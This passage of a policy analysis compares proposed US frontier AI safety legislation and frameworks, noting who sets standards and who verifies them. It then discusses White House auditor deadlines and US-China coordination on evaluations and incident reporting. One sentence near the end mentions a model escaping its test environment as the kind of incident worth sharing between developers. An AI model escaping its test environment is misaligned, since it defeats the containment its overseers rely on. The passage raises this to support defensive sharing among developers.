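|---|---|---|
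| California's recommendations | The state | Independent testers |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal agencies, through the hazard scale | Federal examiners inside companies |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The federal government | Government evaluators inside companies |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator, which must approve a model before release | Independent verification organisations |
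| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |

The FRONTIER Act would help comparison the least, because verifiers without a binding standard could disagree as much as today's assessors do. Its July version at least required a yearly federal report on whether auditors remain independent of the AI industry. The SAFE AI Act would help the most, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. Senator Maria Cantwell has also called for mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

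The White House is moving faster. Its Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*), has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. This should greatly increase outside checking, but unless the auditors work to a common scope, each developer could get a thorough report on a different question.

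#### Coordination between countries

An American standard would not cover Chinese developers that don't operate in the United States. In a report for the World Internet Conference, Qiao and colleagues want countries to coordinate evaluations, verification and incident reporting, and to make test tools and standard methods available to countries that lack them. Contributors to the report include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei as well as SaferAI, so there is some interest in such coordination both inside and outside China.

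The hazard scale could make this harder. Defence and intelligence agencies would help to write it, and some of their tests for weapons risks would probably be secret. An American examiner could then rate a model at a certain level, but a Chinese laboratory couldn't run the same test on its own model. Incident reports are easier to share. A description of how a model escaped its test environment needn't include dangerous test questions or model weights, and it helps other developers check their own test environments.
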